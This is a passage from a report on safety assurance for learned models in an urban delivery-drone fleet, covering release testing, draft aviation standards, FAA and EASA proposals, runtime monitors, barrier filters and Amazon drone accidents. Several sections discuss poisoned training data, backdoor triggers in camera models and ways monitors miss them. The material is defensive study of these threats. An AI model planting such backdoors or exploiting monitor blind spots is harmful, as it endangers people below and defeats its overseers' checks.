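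The ten-day stage often misses rarer faults. A version that fails once in 10,000 flights has a 74 per cent chance of completing the stage without a failure, but once the whole fleet carries it, a failure will occur every day or two. An intermediate stage of 200 drones flying for another ten days would add 12,000 flights and lower the bound on the failure rate to 1 in 5,000. By then the operator would have used 20 of the 42 days.

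The choice of drones matters as much as the number. The operator should draw them from every district, because fifty drones from one quiet suburb would encounter few of the hazards in the lakeside district. It should also compare their results with those of drones flying the old version in the same places on the same days, since a windy week can worsen any model's results.

Small differences in error rate between the old and new versions are hard to detect. Suppose the old version makes one wrong judgement per 1,000 flights and the new one makes two. In 3,000 flights, the operator would expect three from the old version and six from the new. But an unchanged model would make six or more about 8 per cent of the time by chance, and the worse model would make three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. An operator that waits for proof of harm before stopping a release may therefore expose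 the whole fleet to a model that makes twice as many errors. A more careful operator would require evidence that the new version is no worse, and would keep the old one ready for a rollback until it had that evidence.

### A written assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a particular version of the model is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim might be that version 31 can choose delivery spots by daylight in 50 named districts without exceeding an agreed failure rate. Smaller claims support the main one, each with its own evidence and assumptions. For a claim about ponds, the evidence might be 3,000 test pictures, and one assumption might be that the camera lens is clean. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step, perhaps by pointing out that none of the pictures shows a pond covered in duckweed.

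The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has sponsored a method for organising the argument for approving a learned system. Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, base the method on "overarching properties", three conditions that any approved system should satisfy. The developers must have described the right behaviour (intent), the system must do what they described (correctness), and anything else in the system must have no unacceptable effect on safety (innocuity). A landing model with a backdoor violates innocuity, even though it can pass every test of correctness on ordinary lawns. Innocuity is far harder to demonstrate when the undescribed behaviour is encoded somewhere among several million parameters.

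The case also has to change with the model. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to keep contracts and specifications as versioned records, updated along with the model, its training data, the conditions of use and the evidence from operation. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) likewise proposes continuous safety assurance throughout a system's life. This means linking each assumption to something the operator measures. If the case assumes that no more than 1 per cent of flights encounter standing water and a wet autumn raises the figure to 4 per cent, the claim about ponds must be reviewed even though the model is the same.

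A continuously updated assurance case can become a formality if the people who want to release the model also write and judge the case. Monitoring detects a gradual loss of accuracy far more readily than it detects a dormant backdoor. It also cannot correct a claim that was wrong from the start unless someone outside the training team can reopen that claim.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

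Aviation authorities usually judge software against a published standard, but no established standard fits learned models. A joint committee of the US-based SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation standards, has worked on the problem since 2019. Its main document is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The process in the draft standard is shaped like a W. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* describes the first V as covering the model's design and validation, and the second as covering its implementation and verification on the target hardware. The standard supplements existing rules for aviation software and hardware. Developers still begin with a functional hazard assessment, which asks how each function of the aircraft could fail and how serious the result would be.

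Approval applies to a machine-learning constituent, which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. A camera model belongs in the same constituent as the software that crops and brightens its images, because a change to either can alter the output.

SAE International and EUROCAE presented the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, but covers only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop learning before they enter service. This includes central training with frozen models, but excludes aircraft that store new competence capsules in flight and the navigator that Jung and colleagues trained by trial and error. The committee plans a second issue that would cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

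The first issue also limits how critical the learned function may be. Aviation engineers give each function a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The draft covers functions only up to level C, where a failure could have major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects, and up to equivalent levels for air traffic systems. If a learned model alone decided where a heavy drone could descend among people, the hazard assessment might well place it above level C, and the developer could not use the standard. The developer might lower the level by adding protection that doesn't depend on the model, such as a monitor that can stop the descent.

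The first issue does not cover information security. Its draft includes requirements for data quality, which may catch careless labelling, but a developer could apparently follow the draft without looking for deliberate poisoning or a backdoor. This is the document's most serious gap for a fleet that trains on pictures of other people's gardens. The committee approved a separate security subgroup only in July 2025.

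Work on ED-324 has been slow. A first SAE ballot in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The security report had the same target, and reports on reinforcement learning and worked examples were due by 30 June 2027. Drone operators can use the drafts to prepare, but they cannot yet claim to comply with a finished standard.

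### EASA's two proposals

ED-324 would give developers a method, but a regulator must also accept it. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* expects EASA to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, so that a developer who follows it would satisfy the corresponding rules. Those rules are also still proposals.

EASA published its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote the specifications in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications cover assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

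EASA divides AI into levels according to the role left to people. At Level 1 it assists them, at Level 2 it makes automatic decisions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The notice covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, which corresponds to Levels 1 and 2. A delivery drone could be Level 2 or Level 3, depending on how it is supervised. If a supervisor watches each descent and can stop it, the drone looks like a Level 2 system. If one person supervises 20 drones and each picks its own landing spot in seconds, it looks more like Level 3, even if the operator's manual says a human oversees it. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

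The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. EASA took comments until 12 August. The paper is guidance that may shape later rules, so it doesn't yet give the operator of a highly automated fleet a settled route to approval.

EASA's description of assurance covers most of the checks that a retrained model needs. It includes robustness testing, monitoring in service, control over how people collect, select and label data, and configuration control (knowing exactly which version of everything is on the aircraft). EASA also asks how an operator would detect data drift and cyber threats after release. This description suits a learning fleet better than the first issue of ED-324 does, although asking an applicant a question is much less demanding than setting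 a test with a pass mark.

### The FAA's proposed Part 108

American regulators focused on the aircraft and its operation. On 7 August 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which handles security, proposed *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (FAA and TSA, 2025), which would create a new Part 108 of the aviation regulations. Operators currently need individual waivers and exemptions to fly drones beyond visual line of sight, a system that DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a patchwork.

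Drones under Part 108 could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including their load. They would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the agency would instead accept their airworthiness based on consensus standards, which industry bodies write and the FAA recognises. The manufacturer would test the aircraft against those standards and set its operating limits.

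FlightGlobal reports that the manufacturer would then submit a declaration of compliance, which the FAA would have to approve. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108*, a trade commentary, objects that this puts the burden on the manufacturer, which would assume full liability once it had declared compliance. For a learning fleet, putting the burden there has an advantage, because the company that retrains the model has the data and can afford the tests. But the company also gains from a quick release, so the reliability of its declaration depends on the standard behind it and the FAA's willingness to check.

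In its fact sheet, the FAA does not mention machine learning or explain whether a retrained model would need a new declaration. Manufacturers would have to keep test data, configuration records and in-service safety data, so an inspector should be able to find out which model version an aircraft carried. The consensus standards would determine whether anyone outside the company examined that version before release.

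Operators would need a permit for lower-risk operations with a limited fleet, or a certificate for larger or riskier ones. A fleet of 1,000 drones would presumably need a certificate, which requires a thorough FAA review and a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling hazards. Restrictions on flights over people would become stricter as population density rises, in five categories.

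The cybersecurity duties are more specific. *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that every operator would need a written policy, reviewed at least once a year, for protecting its software, hardware and networks, limiting staff access to what each job requires, and responding to attacks. The FAA set goals without prescribing particular controls, and the firm warns that this leaves risky room for interpretation.

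Manufacturers would have to protect aircraft from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". The term includes malware and attacks through software suppliers, such as the false updates that reached users of QBase. It excludes physical attacks and jamming.

These duties mainly concern unauthorised access. Operators would clearly have to report an intruder who edited the training labels, but probably not a misleading object on a lawn, even if it corrupted the next model.

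The reporting deadline also works better for visible attacks than for hidden ones. An operator would have to report an incident within 96 hours of when it happened, not of when it was discovered. If an intruder plants a backdoor in March and the trigger first appears in June, the deadline will have passed months before anyone knows of the attack. Manufacturers would have ten days to report an identified hazard. The proposal doesn't define "hazard", although Crowell & Moring think the FAA could reasonably include cybersecurity incidents.

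None of this was in force at the beginning of December 2026. On 3 December, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule had been under review since 10 July at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that examines new regulations. By law, the FAA had until 7 December to issue the rule, and it had already missed its deadline for the proposal by almost a year. The final text may differ from the proposal because the FAA reopened public comments in January 2026 on right of way and on how aircraft make themselves visible electronically.

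### Fixed approval and changing models

Butler and colleagues argue that traditional testing becomes infeasible for millions of drones whose models keep changing, because the number of cases to test grows and interacting drones can fail in ways nobody could predict from one aircraft. Part of this argument holds for the invented fleet. Its operator would request eight or nine approvals a year, and each version would be replaced before it had flown enough to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000.

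Slow approval can also reduce safety. While an authority studies a version that recognises duckweed, the fleet keeps flying with the older version, which fails to recognise it. A three-month wait would also give an operator a reason to save up corrections for one large release, which is harder to test than several small ones.

The argument for approving each frozen version is that retraining can improve a model on average and still make it worse in particular cases, such as ponds. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Approving a frozen version gives an authority a specific model to test, lets aircraft check its signature, and lets an investigator identify which model was flying on the day of an accident.

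Approval of the training process is a useful addition to tests on each retrained version, but should not replace them. A sound process makes good versions more likely, but poisoned recordings can carry genuine signatures and pass through a well-run pipeline. Only tests on the finished version have any chance of detecting their effect on the model. Some operators would prefer an authority to approve the process once and then trust every version it produces, but this would remove the check that matters most after an attack on the data.

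Much of the disagreement is about how much old evidence a new version can reuse. Suppose the operator has full recordings of 300,000 flights on which the old version had no failures, and has kept them out of training. In replay, the new version makes the same decisions on 299,400 of them. Reviewers spend five minutes on each of the other 600, or 50 hours in total, and find that every new decision was safe. The new version then has no known failures on the same 300,000 flights, so the bound of 1 in 100,000 also applies to it, without another 50 days of flying.

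That argument depends on storing the recordings, which would fill 300 terabytes at one gigabyte per flight. It also holds only if future flights resemble the old ones and a changed decision doesn't lead the drone into a situation that the recording doesn't show. Testing on the recordings can't show how the model responds to a trigger that is absent from them. Within those limits, the approach resolves the complaint about starting from zero and still gives the authority a fixed version to approve.

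Butler and colleagues propose a related approach called incremental validation. Engineers would prove the critical parts separately, reason about how the parts combine, and monitor the fleet continuously, relying less on exhaustive testing before release. Butler and colleagues expect such frameworks to take four to six years, but parts of the idea are usable sooner. When the operator retrains a camera model, the flight control software and any independent monitor stay the same, so the existing evidence for both remains valid if the way they connect to the model has not changed.

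An authority could also agree the tests in advance and reserve detailed review for larger changes, such as a new kind of sensor or the first flights in snow. A routinely retrained model that passed these tests could then go to the first 50 drones within days. The FAA's technical staff would have to judge which changes are routine, and that would be difficult while the basic methods are unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report published by the US transport department, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence.

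For now, approving each frozen version is the better rule for a fleet over a city, because none of the alternatives gives an outsider anything comparable to test. The rule excludes aircraft that keep changing their own models in flight, unless the operator freezes and checks each change. An operator that cannot collect the evidence in six weeks can release less often. With 13 weeks between versions, the fleet would have time for both partial stages and for 50 days of flights by all 1,000 drones, but known errors would stay in service longer.

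## Safeguards in flight that do not depend on the learned model

If a fleet flies with a known error for 13 weeks, each aircraft needs a safeguard that stops the error from causing a crash. Runtime assurance provides this with an independent monitor that overrides a learned function when the aircraft nears a safety limit. The monitor only has to detect danger in time, not fly well or find a good delivery spot, so engineers can keep it simple enough to verify.

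### How control passes from the model to a backup

The idea predates today's learned models. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped draft the aviation standard of that name, traces it to the Simplex architecture, a term Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one flies the aircraft.

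On a drone, this cycle repeats many times a second. The learned controller proposes an action, such as flying forward at 8 metres per second. The monitor works out where that action would leave the drone and whether the safe controller could still recover from there. The action goes ahead if it could; otherwise, the safe controller takes over immediately, while recovery is still possible. Zheng and colleagues recommend using the failures that engineers find in testing to set the monitor's thresholds.

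ASTM International standardized this arrangement for drones in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, whose current edition dates from 2021. It covers any "complex function" that engineers haven't developed to the usual aviation standards, including a learned model. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which function controls the aircraft, and a recovery function serves as the backup.

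The standard sets two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safety, and crossing it means the protection has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where recovery begins. The gap between them must leave time for the whole recovery, from the sensor reading to the end of the backup manoeuvre. Designers should also keep false alarms to an agreed rate and prevent chattering, in which control switches rapidly back and forth.

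Protection exists only where both a monitor and a backup work. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the sets of conditions that each monitor covers, and R₁, R₂ and so on are those that each backup covers, the protected conditions are

(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …).

If the only backup is a landing that fails in wind above 9 metres per second, a monitor adds no protection above that speed, even if the monitor itself works in any wind. In such a case, Nagarajan and colleagues say designers can either develop another backup or forbid flight in those conditions.

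They also require the monitor, switch and backup to meet the assurance level that the learned function would have needed without them. A developer who adds a monitor to bring a learned function within the limit of ED-324 must therefore build the monitor to that higher level.

### The barrier condition for a wall

Handing over all control can be abrupt. A control-barrier function lets a monitor change a command only as much as safety requires. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the drone's state x, such as its position and speed, so that h(x) ≥ 0 in every safe state. The controller must then keep

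dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger h is large and may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h does. If h fell as fast as the condition allows, it would equal h(0)e^(−αt) after t seconds, which approaches zero without reaching it.

Take a drone that is flying straight at a wall and must stay at least 2 metres away. If d is its distance from the wall, then h = d − 2, and h falls at the drone's speed, v. The condition becomes

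v ≤ α(d − 2).

With α = 0.5 per second, the drone may fly at up to 10 metres per second when it is 22 metres away, 5 at 12 metres and 1 at 4 metres. If the learned controller commands 8 metres per second at a distance of 12 metres, the filter reduces it to 5. At the same distance, the filter leaves a command of 3 unchanged.

This assumes that the drone can change its speed instantly. Its motors actually change its acceleration, so engineers apply the condition twice. They define h₁ = dh/dt + k₁h and require dh₁/dt ≥ −k₂h₁. With k₁ and k₂ both 0.5 per second, the braking b that the drone needs in front of the wall is

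b ≥ v − 0.25h.

When the drone is 22 metres from the wall and flying at 8 metres per second, the condition requires it to brake at 3 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, the required braking rises to 5 metres per second squared. If the drone can brake at no more than 4, no command satisfies the condition. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) found that a drone can follow its intended path closely and still be unsafe.

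### Braking distance, delay and wind

Engineers can avoid impossible demands by including the stopping distance in h:

h = d − m − vτ − v² / (2(a − w)).

Here m is the margin, τ is the delay between a measurement and the start of braking, a is the strongest braking available in still air, and w is how much of that braking is cancelled by a wind blowing towards the wall. Recovery has to begin by the time h reaches zero. The table assumes a margin of 2 metres, a delay of half a second, braking of 4 metres per second squared and a wind that cancels a quarter of that braking.

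| Speed | Margin | Distance during delay | Braking in still air | Extra for wind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 2 m | 3.0 m | 4.5 m | 1.5 m | 11 m |
| 9 m/s | 2 m | 4.5 m | 10.1 m | 3.4 m | 20 m |
| 12 m/s | 2 m | 6.0 m | 18.0 m | 6.0 m | 32 m |

Doubling a drone's speed from 6 to 12 metres per second nearly triples the distance it needs to stop short of a wall. A drone whose lidar detects walls only 20 metres ahead should therefore fly no faster than 9 metres per second, even if the learned model usually avoids walls without help. A gust stronger than the assumed wind can still push the drone into the safety margin around a wall.

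A barrier filter catches commands that would fly the drone into something its sensors have measured. It needs accurate distances and a realistic model of how the drone moves, and the drone must be able to brake hard enough. The filter will not stop a drone from lowering a parcel into a pond covered in duckweed, because the pond looks like flat ground at a safe distance in the lidar data. That error needs a separate check, such as a rule against releasing parcels over any water marked on a survey map, though this rule would miss ponds dug after the survey.

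### Flight tests of barrier filters

Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025), in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, flew a 2.6-kilogram drone with lidar through a cluttered hallway. Its only command was to fly forward at 1 metre per second, regardless of obstacles. The filter intervened briefly many times, steering the drone round some obstacles and over another, until it hovered at a dead end. In a forest, an operator then tried to crash it into trees and the ground.

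The drone kept the required distance from obstacles in both flights, but in the forest the barrier value often fell below zero because a slight wind disturbed the drone in ways its mathematical model left out. The drone still had distance to spare, but the formal guarantee did not hold at those moments, and a stronger wind might have caused a collision.

A drone with four rotors has to tilt before it can brake, so a filter that limits only acceleration may approve a command that the drone cannot carry out in time. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, İdikut and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a filter that corrects the thrust and turning forces directly, 250 times a second.

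Drones using this safeguard had no collisions in 300 simulated environments with 12, 20 or 28 obstacles, or in flight tests with a real drone. By the arithmetic used for delivery trials, 300 runs without a collision imply a collision rate of at most about 1 in 100 in similar environments.

Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested three filters on a very small drone flying among five moving obstacles. The drone collided when using two of the filters but not when using the third, which had a learned barrier. The paper describes this single scenario as a demonstration, not a statistical comparison.

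Small samples are common in flight testing. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports two field runs in each configuration of a camera-based system for avoiding other aircraft. Even if both runs in a configuration succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 78 per cent.

### Geofences

A geofence is a boundary on a stored map that the aircraft must not cross, such as one around an airport. The barrier condition can enforce it, with h as the distance to the boundary. A geofence protects against a route planner that chooses a forbidden area, or an intruder who changes the route but not the fence. It needs a correct position, a current map and enough room for the aircraft to stop or turn.

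Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safety filter on a modified F-16 fighter with a human pilot. The filter repeatedly predicted whether a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, would keep the jet within its limits. As the jet approached a limit, the filter blended the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup increasing weight.

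During five flights, pilots tried to exceed limits on position, altitude and g-force. The filter kept the aircraft within every limit in all 14 tests. That is a strong result for a first trial on a full-size aircraft, although 14 successes alone do not rule out a failure rate of 19 per cent. Fixed-wing delivery drones would need similar predictions because they cannot stop at a boundary.

The fence can fail if the drone's position estimate is wrong. If an operator set the fence 20 metres inside the real boundary, the undetected drift that Jung and colleagues produced by spoofing would cover that distance in about 18 seconds. The drone could then cross the boundary while its own position estimate still placed it inside.

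### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A barrier filter limits the drone's movement but cannot detect when a camera model has misread an image. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs look for images that the model is likely to get wrong, so that the drone can use another sensor or abandon its descent. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined three kinds of monitor for a model that finds runways in images.

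One monitor used position and angle readings to check that the aircraft was within its approved operating conditions. Another compared each picture's brightness, colour saturation and other simple properties with those of the training pictures. The last checked whether the network's internal values resembled those it had produced when it found runways correctly.

Dario and colleagues tested the three monitors on 2,212 synthetic pictures rather than in flight. The runway model made errors on 20.2 per cent of the pictures. Together, the monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected 39 per cent of the pictures that the model had read correctly. If a drone needed ten accepted pictures in a row to land, and the false alarms were independent, fewer than one descent in 100 would succeed. The researchers conclude that current monitors reject too many good pictures for use in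 safety-critical systems.

When the researchers added slight random noise to the pictures, the monitor of picture properties caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8 per cent of the pictures. With medium frosted blur, it caught about 16 per cent of the errors. Sharifi and colleagues report that fog, rain and lens flare can resemble deliberate tampering and cause false alarms. A backdoor trigger such as a person with an umbrella might cause no alarm, because it hardly changes the brightness of a whole street scene.

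Even a much better detector, with one false alarm per 1,000 pictures, would make about 60 of the invented fleet's 6,000 daily flights abandon their descent for no reason, assuming ten pictures per descent. The drone could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but that would delay recovery further.

### Independent sensors and flight computers

Every monitor depends on its measurements. Under the ASTM standard, the input manager rejects impossible values and checks that readings agree with one another and with how the aircraft can move. If a lidar height reading drops from 30 metres to zero in a tenth of a second, the drone would have to be falling at 300 metres per second. The inertial sensors would show no such fall, so the input manager can reject the reading. Without this check, a false height of zero could make a drone stop its motors in mid-air, as happened when Amazon test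 drones crashed at Pendleton, Oregon.

If two sensors disagree, the drone cannot determine which one is wrong. Three sensors allow a majority vote, provided that they work by different methods. A barometer can estimate altitude from air pressure, but the drone needs a terrain map to convert that into height above a roof. Matching camera images to a stored map can check the drone's position both in flight and in recordings.

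Comparing measurements within one picture can also reveal errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) checks whether the predicted locations of several points on a runway all fit one aircraft position. The check distinguished normal predictions from artificial ones that placed the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true location. It would probably have difficulty detecting an error that moved all the points consistently.

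Redundant flight computers catch a broken chip or corrupted memory, since two working computers can outvote a faulty one. They need separate power supplies so that one electrical fault doesn't stop them all. But three copies of the same faulty model will all give the same wrong answer. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents in engineering, cites experience from nuclear control systems, where the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is to use different designs, so a separate computer running a simple monitor would protect a drone against model errors better than a second copy of the model would.

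### Emergency landing and parachutes

When a monitor rejects the model's plan, a drone whose motors and position sensors work can hover, return home or fly to a landing site that people surveyed in advance. These fallbacks protect against a model that keeps choosing unsafe delivery spots. The operator has to plan every route so that the drone keeps enough battery power to reach the landing site.

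The drone must also be able to handle the wind. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025) reports that some small drones could take off and land in a wind of 20 miles per hour (about 9 metres per second) but not 25, and none succeeded above 25. The tests covered ordinary take-offs and landings, and a damaged drone would probably do worse.

A drone over a dense city may be unable to reach the nearest surveyed landing site, so some researchers use cameras to find a place to land. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) reports safer landings in four urban settings than at randomly chosen positions, which are a weak baseline. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system, tested in simulation and on drone hardware, that plans a landing on a roof after a monitor raises an alarm and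 avoids hazards such as construction work.

*Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) used GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, to choose emergency landing spots. The model succeeded every time in selected scenes with one clearly safe choice, but city-wide tests also produced failures involving obstructed roofs and highways. Although such systems may well be safer than descending blindly, they are themselves learned, so they do not meet the Simplex requirement for a simple, verified backup.

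A parachute can help after the motors or flight control software fail. When sensors detect a fall or an extreme tilt, the system stops the motors so that the rotors don't cut or tangle the lines, and a spring or gas charge throws out the canopy. The system needs its own power and, above all, enough height.

Suppose detection takes half a second and opening takes another 1.5 seconds. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that starts falling from a hover covers

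½ × 9.8 × 2² ≈ 20 metres

in those two seconds, and it needs more height for the canopy to slow it. From 10 metres it would hit the ground after 1.4 seconds, before the parachute had opened. Many deliveries end at about that height, close to people and houses.

A parachute is more likely to open in time if it is released higher up, but the wind can then carry the drone farther. A drone that descends 80 metres under its parachute at 5 metres per second takes 16 seconds. In that time, an 8-metre-per-second wind could carry it about 128 metres, perhaps from a park to a road.

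The parachute landing in Zipline's March 2025 test was an easier case than a sudden fall over a street. DroneDJ's *Zipline shows how real drone safety testing gets done* reports that the remaining motors kept the aircraft flying until it reached the docking area. But the parachute protected against a fault in the flight control software, which a monitor of the camera model would not have caught.

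### Shared causes of failure

A monitor is much less useful if it tends to fail when the model does. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such error in 100. If the failures are independent, the monitor misses a dangerous error on one flight in 100,000, or about once every 17 days in the hypothetical fleet.

If one in ten of the controller's errors has a cause that also disables the monitor, the monitor misses all of those and 1 per cent of the others, or 10.9 per cent of all errors. An undetected dangerous error then occurs on about one flight in 9,200, or roughly once every day and a half.

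Systems that share a sensor can fail together. If the navigator, the geofence and the return to a surveyed landing site all use the same satellite position, a single spoofing attack can cause errors in all three. Sharifi and colleagues describe attacks that add objects to a camera feed or remove them from it. If an attack removes a pedestrian, a second program that uses the same feed may also miss the pedestrian, even if its code is very different.

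Shared training data causes a similar problem. Dario and colleagues' monitor, built from the network's internal values, learns from examples where the model's answer matched the label. If a poisoned label marks a pond as "lawn" and the model gives the same wrong answer, that answer counts as correct, and the monitor can learn to accept it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor for test pilots that learns from simulated flights, so it could miss a hazard that the simulation left out.

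An operator that retrains both the model and its monitor on the same recordings every six weeks could corrupt both in one release. A learned monitor needs its own recordings and labels, preferably produced by different staff. Keeping the monitor unchanged across releases would also let engineers compare successive models against the same check.

The monitor and the model may also share a computer, in which case a crash may stop both, and an intruder may be able to switch the monitor off. Nagarajan and colleagues require designers to protect the monitor from corruption by unchecked data. Engineers can test for all these shared causes of failure by feeding the drone false positions, blocking its camera and stopping the model's computer, then checking whether the monitor still works.

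ASTM presents runtime assurance as a way to upgrade a learned function after certification with fewer changes to its approval. This claim is reasonable for obstacle avoidance, because a lidar barrier can limit a retrained model just as it limited the old one. The claim is much less convincing for recognising ponds, because no simple monitor can reliably supply the right answer, so each new version still needs full testing on that task. In the standard, ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

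## Calculating and reducing harm to people and city infrastructure

When a model and its monitor both fail, the drone comes down on whatever is below it. Roofs, roads, grass and water cover most of a city, so most crashes hit nobody. An operator can estimate how many people its crashes will kill by multiplying five numbers.

### The ground-risk formula

The expected number of deaths per flight is

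E = p × A × ρ × s × k.

Here p is the chance that a flight ends in a crash, A is the area in which the drone would hit anyone present, and ρ is the number of people per unit area. s is the share of those people with no shelter overhead, and k is the chance that a hit is fatal.

Suppose the invented fleet crashes once in 100,000 flights, so p is 10⁻⁵. Each crash endangers 5 square metres of a city with 2,000 people per square kilometre, 20 per cent of them unsheltered, and half of all hits kill. That area contains an average of 0.01 people, 0.002 of them unsheltered. Each crash causes 0.001 deaths on average, and each flight causes 10⁻⁸. The fleet makes 2.19 million flights a year, which gives about 22 crashes and 0.022 deaths a year, or one death every 46 years.

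The city-wide average density of unsheltered people understates the danger during a delivery, because customers come outside to watch. One person within 10 metres of the drone amounts to one unsheltered person per 314 square metres, eight times the average in the example.

### When one model brings down many drones

The annual figure is based on drones crashing one at a time, for unrelated reasons. On average, 167 of the fleet's drones are in the air at once. If one faulty model made them all crash, at 0.001 expected deaths per crash, the expected number of deaths would be 167 × 0.001, or about 0.17. A 13 per cent yearly chance of such an event would add 0.022 expected deaths a year, doubling the annual risk.

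That 13 per cent is the 22 ordinary crashes a year divided by 167. The crash area, the population and the other factors cancel out because they affect both kinds of crash equally. Shared faults therefore matter more as individual aircraft become more reliable. If engineers reduced ordinary crashes to one in a million flights, a 1.3 per cent yearly chance of losing every airborne drone would double the risk. With a new version every six weeks, the fleet would reach the original 13 per cent if about one release in 66 had such a fault.

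Losing all 167 drones is the worst case. A model that mistakes ponds for lawns, for example, does harm only when drones descend, because the flight control software keeps the others in the air. A staged release should also expose most of the common faults while only 50 drones have the new version and about eight of those are airborne. The greater danger is a fault that goes undetected until the whole fleet has the new version, such as one that appears only in the first heavy snow. Even with such a fault, an independent monitor that saved nine in ten drones would reduce the expected deaths to 0.017.

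### Four accidents in American cities

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones struck the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart and apparently for the same reason. The independent website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces the findings of the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). An Amazon ground crew scanned the area from rooftops at about 6:58 a.m. and found no obstacles. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the Amazon crew's next scan was not due until about midday. The crane operator estimated the crane's height at 197 feet (60 metres), and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet.

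The first drone hit the crane at 9:49. According to the flight data in NTSB Reports, the second drone left the delivery centre at 9:56, more than seven minutes after the first stopped recording. A rule that closed a route as soon as a drone on it lost contact would have kept the second drone on the ground.

Both batteries came loose and caught fire. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that a hazardous-materials crew responded. BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026) adds that medics checked one person for smoke inhalation. The NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause and do not explain why neither drone avoided the crane.

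Amazon said its own review found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. The company still added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem". The association has the better argument because, even if each drone worked as designed, Amazon sent both along a route it had last checked before the crane went up.

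The accident in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025 was much milder. An MK30 had delivered a parcel and was climbing away when a propeller caught a thin overhead internet cable. The motors shut down and the drone made a controlled descent, according to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. Amazon said "This was not a crash" and called it a "Safe Contingent Landing". The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB classed the accident as a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

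On 4 February 2026, another MK30 hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas. BGR reports that the drone was in vertical flight and that nobody was hurt. Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reports that firefighters found no fire and that the building had minimal damage. Amazon said it was investigating, but the press accounts from that month give no cause.

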